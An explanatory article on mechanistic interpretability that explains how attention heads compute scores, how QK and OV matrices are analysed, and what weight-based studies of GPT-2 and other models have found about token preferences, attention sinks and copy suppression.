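# Query-key analysis of attention heads, and how far attention patterns can be explained without running the full model

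## How an attention head decides where to look

An attention head is a small, repeated component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It copies information from some words of a text to others. For each word, the head computes a set of weights, one for every word up to and including that word, which determine how much information it copies from each. Researchers use query-key analysis to try to explain, from the numbers inside the head, why one word gets most of the weight and its neighbour almost none. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. In this field, to "attend" to a word only means to give it a large weight.

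### From text to vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The splits can look arbitrary: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and otherwise becomes "R" and "alph". An embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and the model replaces every token with its vector.

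A token's embedding is the first state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so information stays in it unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads can move information from one position to another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one complete run of this process on an input.

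Each attention head works in a much smaller space than the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Its head dimension, the size of the space each head works in, is 64. Mistral-Small-24B has 40 layers of 32 heads, a residual stream 5,120 wide and a head dimension of 128. *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) lists these sizes for fourteen public models.

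### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the calculation in the first transformer, which was built for machine translation. To compute its output at one position, the query position, a head multiplies the residual stream vector there, x_q, by a learned matrix W_Q to get a short vector, the query. At every position it may attend to (a key position), it multiplies the residual stream vector x_k by a second learned matrix, W_K, to get a key, and by a third, W_V, to get a value. The names suggest a table lookup, in which the keys that best match the query determine which values are returned, but the head returns a blend of values.

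The head compares a query with a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The head then divides the sum by √d, where d is the head dimension, to get the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues justify the division by noting that if the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with 64 entries its typical size is 8. They suspected that dot products this large would push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training gets little signal.

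A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token, so a causal mask sets the score of every position after the query position to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of these exponentials. Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights are positive and sum to one. Together, the weights make up the attention pattern.

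Last, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and an output matrix W_O maps the sum back to the full width of the residual stream, where the model adds it in. Vaswani and colleagues instead described joining the results of all the heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and summing the outputs. Because the two are equivalent, researchers can study a head by itself, at least as far as its direct output goes.

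### A worked example

Suppose the head dimension is two and the third token of a text has the query (√2, √2). A token can attend to itself and to the tokens before it, so three keys are available.

| Key position | Key | Dot product with query | Score (divided by √2) | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
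| 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's weighted sum is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33). W_O then maps this sum into the residual stream.

The weights depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, and a token that scores one point higher than another always gets e (about 2.7) times as much weight. Each weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Raising the third score from 0 to 2 lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the first token's key and score stay the same. Because the weights have to sum to one, the head must distribute all of its weight even when no key matches the query.

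### The query and key weights only count as a product

Write the score out in terms of the residual stream, leaving aside the constant bias terms that some models add:

score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d = x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k / √d

The two weight matrices are adjacent in the score formula, so one can multiply them together once to get the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. Up to the constant √d, the score is then x_q^T W_QK x_k, which no longer contains the query and key vectors. Elhage and colleagues made this rewriting standard in interpretability. Researchers use it only for analysis, because running a model this way would be what Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient". In GPT-2 small, W_QK has 589,824 entries per head, while W_Q and W_K together have only 98,304.

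A single entry of a query or key therefore has no meaning by itself. In the worked example, doubling the query and halving all three keys leaves the scores at 2, 1 and 0. Rotating the queries and keys together by any angle also leaves the scores unchanged. Two heads with quite different W_Q and W_K can thus produce identical attention, and the value of any one entry, such as the seventh number of the query, is an accident of training.

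The expression x_q^T W_QK x_k is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. Most query-key analysis relies on this property. If x_q and x_k are each a sum of two parts, the score is exactly the sum of four terms, one for each pairing of a query part with a key part. The analyst chooses the parts, and methods differ in that choice.

A bilinear form can treat its two sides differently, so the score with "Aunt" as query and "Sally" as key can differ from the score with the roles reversed. O'Desky measured how symmetric the QK matrices are in 9,512 heads across fourteen models. In each model, at least 76% of heads were more symmetric than expected from random weights. So heads have some tendency to score a pair of vectors similarly in both directions.

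The QK matrix is also much simpler than its size suggests. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, and since W_QK passes through the small space of queries and keys, its rank is at most the head dimension. In GPT-2 small that is 64 out of 768. At least 704 independent directions of the residual stream therefore have no effect at all on a given head's queries, and the same goes for its keys. (In the Mistral model the heads overlap as well: there are only 8 sets of keys per layer for 32 sets of queries, so heads share keys in groups of four.)

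The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard tool for analyzing such a matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by singular value, which measures each piece's strength. For a QK matrix, each piece pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side. The piece contributes to the score when x_q has a component along the query direction and x_k has a component along the key direction.

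### Where to attend and what to write

The value and output weights combine in the same way, into the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues concluded from this that the QK matrix sets where the head attends and the OV matrix sets what it writes once it has attended, a distinction the rest of the field has adopted. A token that receives a weight of 0.3 has the same effect on the head's output regardless of why it received that weight.

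They offer a thought experiment to justify treating the two apart. Run the model once and record every attention pattern. Then run it again with those patterns frozen in place. In the models they studied, which had attention layers and no MLPs, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity was in the patterns. (They left out layer normalisation, described below, which complicates this a little.)

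The division is easy to see in a very small model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one layer and one head to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The QK side gives larger numbers higher scores, almost regardless of which number is at the query position. Increasing a number by one adds about 1.24 to its score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The OV side copies whatever the head attends to. When Gross and colleagues took the SVD of the table of query-key products for every pair of numbers, the largest singular value was around 7,800 and the next around 13. A single component therefore accounts for nearly all of the table, though heads in real language models are seldom this simple.

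### Normalisation and position

Two details of real transformers complicate the formula. One is layer normalisation, which most models apply to the residual stream vector before each head reads it. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into W_Q and W_K, but the divisor changes with the input.

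The dot product itself does not depend on where a token stands, so the model needs a position encoding. With learned position encodings, as in GPT-2, the model adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream carries position along with everything else. Rotary encodings, which are common in newer models, instead rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, without changing the residual stream. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. O'Desky's formulas show that a rotary head has in effect a separate QK matrix for each distance, with a different rotation between W_Q^T and W_K.

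### Why this token?

The weights of a head are fixed once training ends, so anyone with the model file can compute W_QK. The vectors x_q and x_k depend on the text. In the first layer they are little more than embeddings, which one can also look up. In later layers they contain whatever earlier heads and MLPs have added for that text, and the sure way to get them is to run the model.

The vectors are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so researchers describe them in terms of features. Ferrando and colleagues note that "feature" has no agreed definition. It usually means a property of the input that a person can recognise, such as "this is a first name", and in practice researchers represent it as a direction in activation space. One common way to find such directions is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features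 from a large dictionary. The reconstruction is never perfect, so part of each vector stays unexplained.

Researchers test whether a part of the model matters by ablating it, which means overwriting its activation and seeing how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation from a different input. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on the key token's position, and average accuracy moved from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so position evidently did not matter there. Zeroing can mislead, though, because it may put a network in a state that no real text would produce.

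With these tools, researchers can fairly easily show that a head attended to a token and that this changed the output, but this does not explain why the head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and breaks off a sentence later, after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". An earlier method from the same group, which froze the attention patterns, had traced this answer to the first "Sally". That amounts to saying that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues call "not a useful explanation". Researchers call heads that continue repeated text in this way induction heads, but the name does not explain what in the query matched what in the key, or why the other tokens scored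 lower.

The score alone can't explain why a head attended to a token, because different combinations of matches can produce the same number. A score of 2 could come from one strong match, fifty weak ones, or a large match that is partly cancelled by something else. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still struggle to explain why a head attended to a particular token, though this looks like the simplest question to ask about it.

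## What counts as explaining an attention pattern without running the model

An explanation of attention can account for a single attention score, the whole attention pattern, the vector the head writes into the residual stream, or the text the model produces. Each depends on the one before it but also on something else, so an explanation that is correct for one can fail for the next. "Without running the model" is also imprecise, because several methods that skip the full forward pass still need part of one.

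### From scores to patterns

A score is the easiest of the four to explain because it is bilinear, so it can be split exactly into contributions from pairs of query and key parts. Kamath and colleagues list these contributions for SAE features, but they note that the list "does not directly explain the attention pattern itself", which also depends on the other tokens' scores.

An attention pattern depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that GPT-2's key bias therefore has no effect on attention. The model adds the same bias vector to every key, and for a given query, the dot product with that vector is the same at every key position. An exact list of contributions to one score could have this term at the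 top, even though it explains nothing about where the head attends.

Changes that do alter the gaps between scores can have very different effects:

| Scores | Weights | Change | New weights | Attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, −5 | 0.9933, 0.0067, 0.00005 | Third score rises by 4, to −1 | 0.9909, 0.0067, 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 5, 4.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | Second score rises by 1, to 5.5 | 0.38, 0.62 | 24% |

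A small change in a token's own score changes its attention weight w by about w(1 − w) times as much. This factor is highest, at 0.25, when w is one half, and almost zero when w is close to 0 or 1. Large errors in the low scores can therefore leave the attention pattern almost unchanged, while a small error between two leading tokens can reverse their order. For this reason, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post from a research stream led by Lee Sharkey, trains its dictionaries of query and key features to reproduce attention patterns instead of the queries and keys.

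Competition between keys can also act as a rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic tool for browsing attention heads, observes that a head can give one kind of token priority over another. If keys of kind A get higher scores than keys of kind B, the head attends mainly to B only when the text contains no A. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0. B gets 85% of the attention when A is absent and 2% when A is present, although B's score is 4 both times. An analysis of only the query and B's key would miss this effect. Luger and colleagues say they have so far studied only individual query-key pairs and don't know how often heads work this way.

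### From patterns to outputs

The head's output is a sum of value vectors, and the attention pattern supplies only the weights in that sum. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token's contribution also depends on the length of its vector after the value and output weights have transformed it. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a tiny value vector can therefore contribute less than one with a weight of 0.1. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for direction, since vectors that point in opposite directions cancel.

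Many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first in the text) that attracts attention largely regardless of what the text says. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens consistently have much smaller value vectors than other tokens. Since a head has to put all of its weight somewhere, attending to a sink lets it write almost nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced the effect by training a single head to output zero for flagged tokens and to copy its input for the rest. During training, one token's value vector shrank towards zero, and the flagged tokens attended to it. "It attends to the first token" may therefore describe such a pattern accurately but leave out that the head is adding very little to the output.

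### From outputs to behaviour

A head's output passes through all the later layers before it affects the model's behaviour. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing the heads that attended most to the first token made consistently little difference to accuracy.

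A head that writes something substantial can also look unimportant if another head compensates for its loss. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been compensating by attending to tokens they would otherwise have ignored.

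An older dispute concerned this last step, from attention to behaviour. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, topped with one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and quite different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found neither to be reliably true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then searched, one text at a time, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly the same, and they often succeeded. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", with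 the same prediction. (There were exceptions. When the network had to recognise diabetes from hospital records, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had too much freedom. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one number fixed, and the weights it found did not have to be ones that a trained model could produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. On two news datasets, they found that fixed, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so these datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

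As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the patterns differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes every word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the substitute model's weights. The original weights evidently carried information that the substitutes lacked about which words matter. On a set of anemia records, however, the substitute weights did just as well.

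Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes what the model does. They agreed that their results should worry anyone who reads attention weights as the one faithful account. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why researchers would use attention to find out which input words mattered, since saliency methods were already designed for that purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate and describes how the field moved from looking at attention weights to removing heads and measuring the effect.

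Both sides took the attention weights as given and asked what followed from them, whereas query-key analysis is meant to explain why the weights are what they are. Such an explanation could be complete even if the weights had no effect on the output. Jain and Wallace's results are therefore not an objection to query-key analysis, although they limit what we can infer from it about behaviour. One of their explanations also applies to transformers. In a recurrent network, the vector at each word may contain information from any other word. The same is true of the residual stream at each earlier position after the first layer, so a large weight on a position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there matters.

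### Testing an explanation

The most direct test is to compare the predicted pattern with the real one, for example by total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, which equals the share of attention that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. In *Positional kernels of attention heads*, a post about GPT-2 small, replacing the keys with a simplified version typically moves about 5% of the attention.

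*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a related measure. The researchers had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text of a sentence alone. To score a program, they compare the predicted and actual patterns entry by entry, and divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. If the distance is D, this ratio is (1 − D)/(1 + D). The average score for GPT-2 is 69% in the main text and 61% in an appendix, which corresponds to moving roughly 18% or 24% of the attention. These programs are a good deal less accurate than the simplified keys, but they also start from much less information.

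KL divergence, another common measure, heavily penalises a prediction that gives almost no weight to a token that has some in the true pattern. If the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, predictions of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.999, 0.001) are about equally far off in total variation distance, but their KL divergences from the true pattern are 0.037 and 0.37. Neither measure takes value vectors into account, so an error on an attention sink counts as much as an error on a token that determines the answer.

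Researchers can get around this by replacing the real pattern with the predicted one, running the model and measuring how much worse it gets. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of all heads with programs, starting with the best-fitting ones, and perplexity (how poorly the model predicts text) rose by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5–10% of heads, so the test does catch bad patterns. But in one of the models, TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads did no more harm than replacing them. Hayes and colleagues think that the heads they replaced first were mostly sinks. Sharkey's group ran the same kind of test on its dictionaries and recovered almost all of the model's performance, but acknowledged that removing the attention patterns altogether had not hurt the model very much either. A good result on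 this test is therefore weak evidence unless deleting the same heads would have made the model much worse.

Researchers can also intervene on the queries or keys. Kamath and colleagues scaled down the features for "name of aunt or uncle" at the "Sally" token, only where the chosen heads compute their keys, and the model began to suggest generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features matter, but it can't show that the list of features is complete. Other heads can also compensate for the change and hide the effect of a feature that matters.

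A further test is to predict attention on new inputs. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature attributions on individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit the attributions had not shown. The results of such a test also depend on the choice of inputs. For another head, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities in a country and one foreign city, and in 98% of them the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The same head's behaviour in ordinary text was much harder to fit to this rule.

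A proof can rule out surprises like these, which no finite set of examples can do. Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds for their small models hold for every possible input, though a valid bound can still be too weak to be informative.

### How much of the model has to run

Most methods for heads beyond the first layer, including Kamath and colleagues' attributions, need the actual activations at the head's input. To explain a head in the seventh of twelve layers on a given text, they require running the first six layers on that text. A finished program from Hayes and colleagues needs only the text, but writing and selecting the programs required attention patterns recorded from many runs of the model. Most of the tests above also involve running the model, if only to obtain the true pattern for comparison.

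Some methods need only the weights and a few statistics from sample text. The statistics are needed because the softmax denominator, a sum of exponentials, depends on every token the head can attend to, and the weights don't show which tokens tend to appear in a text. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2* finds that for six of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, this sum depends mostly on the query's position and is similar for many different texts. One can therefore measure it once on a calibration text and treat it as a constant, after which the analysis needs no more forward passes. The constant is only approximate. The Bible, which has many line breaks between verses, gives a lower sum than other texts for one of these heads and a higher sum for another.

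Strictly speaking, only an analysis of the weights alone avoids running the model. Kamoda and colleagues work this way on the first layer of GPT-2, where a head's input, including the divisor in layer normalisation, depends only on the token and its position. However, the weights don't show how often two features occur together, or how strongly. Sharkey's group warns that a query feature and a key feature may have a large product in the weights because they never appear in the same text, so their overlap did no harm in training.

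## Reading token preferences from the weights alone

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so one can work out in advance how well a head matches any query token with any key token. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column for each vocabulary entry. Putting it on both sides of the QK matrix gives a table with a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token:

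table = W_E^T W_QK W_E

The entry for query token a and key token b is e_a^T W_QK e_b, where e_a and e_b are their embeddings. Apart from the division by √d, this is the score the head would give b if the residual stream held only embeddings, with no position information and no normalisation. Computing the table requires no input text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the table has about 2.5 billion entries for each head, and researchers usually compute only a few rows or search for the largest entries.

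Entries in different rows are hard to compare because only differences within a row affect attention. A row of large numbers may reflect no preference at all. Elhage and colleagues mention this problem and see no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

### Skip-trigrams

The table is most useful in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, where the heads read embeddings and write directly to the logits. A second table, W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, gives the change in every next-token logit when the head attends fully to a given token. Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. In "keep … in mind", for example, the query token "in" attends to the earlier "keep", which raises the logit of "mind".

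Searching the tables of small trained models for large entries turned up many such triples. One links "Israel" and "K" to "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying, where attending to a token raised the logit of that same token. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, as measured by a statistic based on eigenvalues. Some copying made up for quirks of the tokenizer. For example, given the fragment "R", a head could attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

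The tables also reveal mistakes that would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's behavior. The QK table relates the earlier token to the current one, and the OV table relates the earlier token to the next one, but neither relates all three. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

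Even a one-layer model can do more than a list of skip-trigrams, because keys compete in the softmax. Suppose the current token is always Q, and the right next token is T if the two tokens before it are A C or B D, and F if they are A D or B C. If each earlier token simply added a fixed amount to T's lead over F, the leads after A C and B D would have the same total as the leads after A D and B C. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no such amounts exist. Two attention heads can nevertheless solve the task. The first attends to B when B is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and raises T, or to D and raises F. The second head does the same with A in place of B, and with T and F swapped. The table entry for C is the same in every text, but C has an effect only when no higher-scoring token is present. (Elhage and colleagues acknowledge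 in a footnote that the pattern depends on all the available tokens.)

### The four terms of a first-layer score

Real models also need position information. In GPT-2, the residual stream vector at the start of the first layer is the token's embedding e plus a learned vector p for its position. Layer normalisation then divides the vector by σ, the standard deviation of its entries, and its other steps fold into the weights. Writing i for the query position and j for the key position, and W for the QK matrix after folding, the score multiplied by √d is

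(e_i + p_i)^T W (e_j + p_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Because the expression is bilinear, it equals the sum of four terms, each divided by σ_i σ_j:

- token-token: e_i^T W e_j
- token-position: e_i^T W p_j
- position-token: p_i^T W e_j
- position-position: p_i^T W p_j

The decomposition is exact, but its terms are not quite independent. Each σ depends on both the token and its position, so moving a token changes the size of its token-token term slightly.

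The same algebra works in later layers, where the residual stream is e + p + r and r is everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. The query-key product then has nine terms, and the weights alone don't determine the five that contain r.

### How GPT-2's first layer joins split words

Kamoda and colleagues used this expansion to study detokenization, in which early layers combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. Their version has six terms because GPT-2 adds a bias vector to every query. That bias forms one product with the key's token and another with its position, and neither depends on the query token. To see which terms mattered, they removed each in turn from the scores, recomputed the softmax and measured the KL divergence between the original and recomputed patterns.

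| Query side | Key side | What Kamoda and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | Matches particular pairs, such as "iens" with " sap" |
| Position | Position | Rises and falls in waves, high near the query |
| Query bias | Position | Rises with position, favouring recent tokens |
| Query bias | Token | Tends to favour rare tokens |
| Token | Position | Contributes little |
| Position | Token | Contributes little |

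For the token-token term, they fixed the second piece of a split word as the query and ranked the whole vocabulary as possible keys. GPT-2 splits " sapiens" into " sap" and "iens". With "iens" as the query, " sap" ranked first in heads 4 and 7, and "Al", which makes "Aliens", ranked second in head 7. The query "tarian" matched "Liber", and "yo" matched "Tok". The same heads also linked whole words that belong together: " Korea" matched " North" and " South", " Einstein" matched " Albert", and " chloride" matched elements including sodium and copper.

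In head 1, by contrast, the highest scores lie on the diagonal of the table, where query and key are the same token. Its token-token terms range from −47 to 127, compared with −35 to 31 for head 7. The model divides these numbers by 8, the square root of the head dimension, before the softmax. A token scoring 31 higher than another therefore gets about 48 times as much weight, and one scoring 127 higher gets nearly eight million times as much.

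Kamoda and colleagues then tested whether pairs with high token-token scores are common in real text. For every query token, they compared the scores of all 50,257 keys with counts of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They measured the match with AUROC, which is 0.5 when the ranking is no better than random and 1 when all the tokens that precede the query token in the corpus outrank the rest. The average was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6, but 0.40 for head 1 and 0.29 for head 5, the lowest. This is good evidence that several heads have learned which tokens go together, but weaker evidence for detokenization, because the counts don't distinguish pairs of whole words, such as "North Korea", from pieces of a word that the tokenizer split.

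Recognising a matching piece is only useful if it is nearby, and the position terms take care of that. The term from the query bias and the key's position rises steadily along the text, so among the tokens a head can attend to, the latest score highest. Kamoda and colleagues compare it to ALiBi, a scheme that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score by design. GPT-2 had learned something similar in training. The position-position term has waves, but it too is high close to the query. After the softmax, the sum of the two concentrates attention on the nearest tokens, and the waves almost vanish. (The result is in effect a positional kernel, the attention a head would pay to each position if every token were the same.)

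Normalisation matters most at the first position of the text, where the position vector's exceptionally large variance makes σ large. Dividing a negative score by a large σ moves it closer to zero, which lifts the first token above tokens whose scores stay strongly negative. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how GPT-2 makes its first token an attention sink, at least while the text is short enough that the nearest tokens don't outscore it. Some earlier analyses ignored σ and so would have missed this effect.

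To check the closeness bias, Kamoda and colleagues ran the first attention layer on OpenWebText texts and averaged the attention from position 500. Head 7 attended to the nearest tokens, much as its position terms predicted. Head 1 mostly attended to the query token itself, which its position terms did not predict. They attribute this to the head's very strong token-token term. Predictions from the position terms alone can therefore be badly wrong when another term is larger, although the full six-term sum would be exact.

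This check covered only the position terms. Kamoda and colleagues compared the token-pair preferences with corpus counts, which show that the preferences are sensible but don't measure how much of the attention in real text comes from them. In detokenization, a word that is already a single token needs no joining, so something should switch off the attention to its neighbour, but they had not found where in the weights this happens. Their expansion also depends on GPT-2's design. Models with rotary encodings don't add position vectors to the residual stream, and models such as Llama 3 have no query bias.

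### A test near the end of the network

In later layers, an analyst has to guess what the residual stream contains before building a table. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Copy Suppression* for L10H7, a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers (layers and heads are numbered from zero). Earlier work had found that this head lowered the logit of the right answer on certain narrow tasks, which seemed an odd behavior for training to produce.

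Their explanation is that the head corrects naive copying. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war". If this is right, the query should contain a prediction of the next token, and the key should identify the token at its position. McDougall and colleagues therefore put two different sets of vectors on the two sides of the QK matrix:

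table = W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

The query side used each token's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. The key side used the first layer's MLP output for that token alone, called the model's effective embedding, instead of the raw embedding. For copy suppression, each row of the resulting query-key matrix should have its largest entry on the diagonal, where the predicted token and the earlier token are the same. This held for 95.72% of the rows.

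GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a strong diagonal could just mean the head matches similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with effective embeddings on both sides, and the diagonal entries ranked much lower. This supports the idea that the head compares a prediction with an earlier token, whereas head 1 in the first layer compares one token with another.

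The corresponding output table was also close to what they expected. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything else. They kept only the part of each attended token's contribution to the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with average values. They used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's predictions, and compared that with the change from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only the output preserved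 81.1%, and restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2%.

The 76.9% is a strong result for a whole head on ordinary text, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour the weights alone predict, because the experiment required running the model. It took the attention weights from a forward pass and used the model's intermediate predictions to choose which tokens to keep. The result shows that the head acts mainly on tokens the model already expects, but it doesn't predict how much attention each one gets. When McDougall and colleagues also reduced the queries to unembedding vectors, as the table assumes, they recovered less of the effect. They say that the idealised table does not fully represent how the head works, and that they can't explain exactly when copy suppression becomes active or how strongly.

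Later work supports the general picture of suppression but complicates the details. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that L10H7 and another late head, L11H10, suppress the country named in a question about a fact. Removing the country's identity from their outputs weakened the suppression in layer 10 but left it strong in layer 11, so something else also contributes. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a small model developed a suppressing head alongside a copying head. Because the two work in parallel, the suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output, so it can't be correcting a prediction in its query. It seems to fine-tune the copying instead.

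*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tests how much a suppressing head's effect depends on its own weights. Dahiya and Blondin followed three Pythia models, using checkpoints published from throughout training, on sentences that mention Mary and John and stop just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models preferred "John". In the smallest model, the head that would later suppress the repeated name then gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Copying the corresponding head's final weights into the early version of each model produced 35–68% of the improvement that full training brought. A large part of the behaviour evidently comes from the head's weights, but the same weights do less when the rest of the network supplies different inputs.

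### What a head writes is easier to read

The OV matrix suits this kind of analysis better than the QK matrix because an OV table requires a guess about only one input, and its effect on the logits is nearly linear. A QK table requires a good guess about two vectors, and the softmax then makes each attention weight depend on all the other scores. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, relied on these advantages of the OV matrix to survey whole models, including Llama-3.1 70B, without running them.

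Their method, MAPS, multiplies the embedding matrix, the OV matrix and the unembedding matrix to score every token as a possible output for every attended token. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they take pairs such as France and Paris and count how often the capital is among the head's top outputs for the country, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs pass. They tested 20 relations in six models. Reversing the signs of the scores finds heads that suppress a relation, and in GPT-2 small this recovered the heads already known to suppress names.

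Elhelo and Geva then ran the models to test the scores. They gave Llama-3.1 8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. For country to capital, the correlation between the predicted and observed scores was 0.85, whether the head attended normally or only to the country. For the last letter of a word, the correlation was 0.67 when the head attended only to the word and 0.36 when it could attend to the rest of the prompt.

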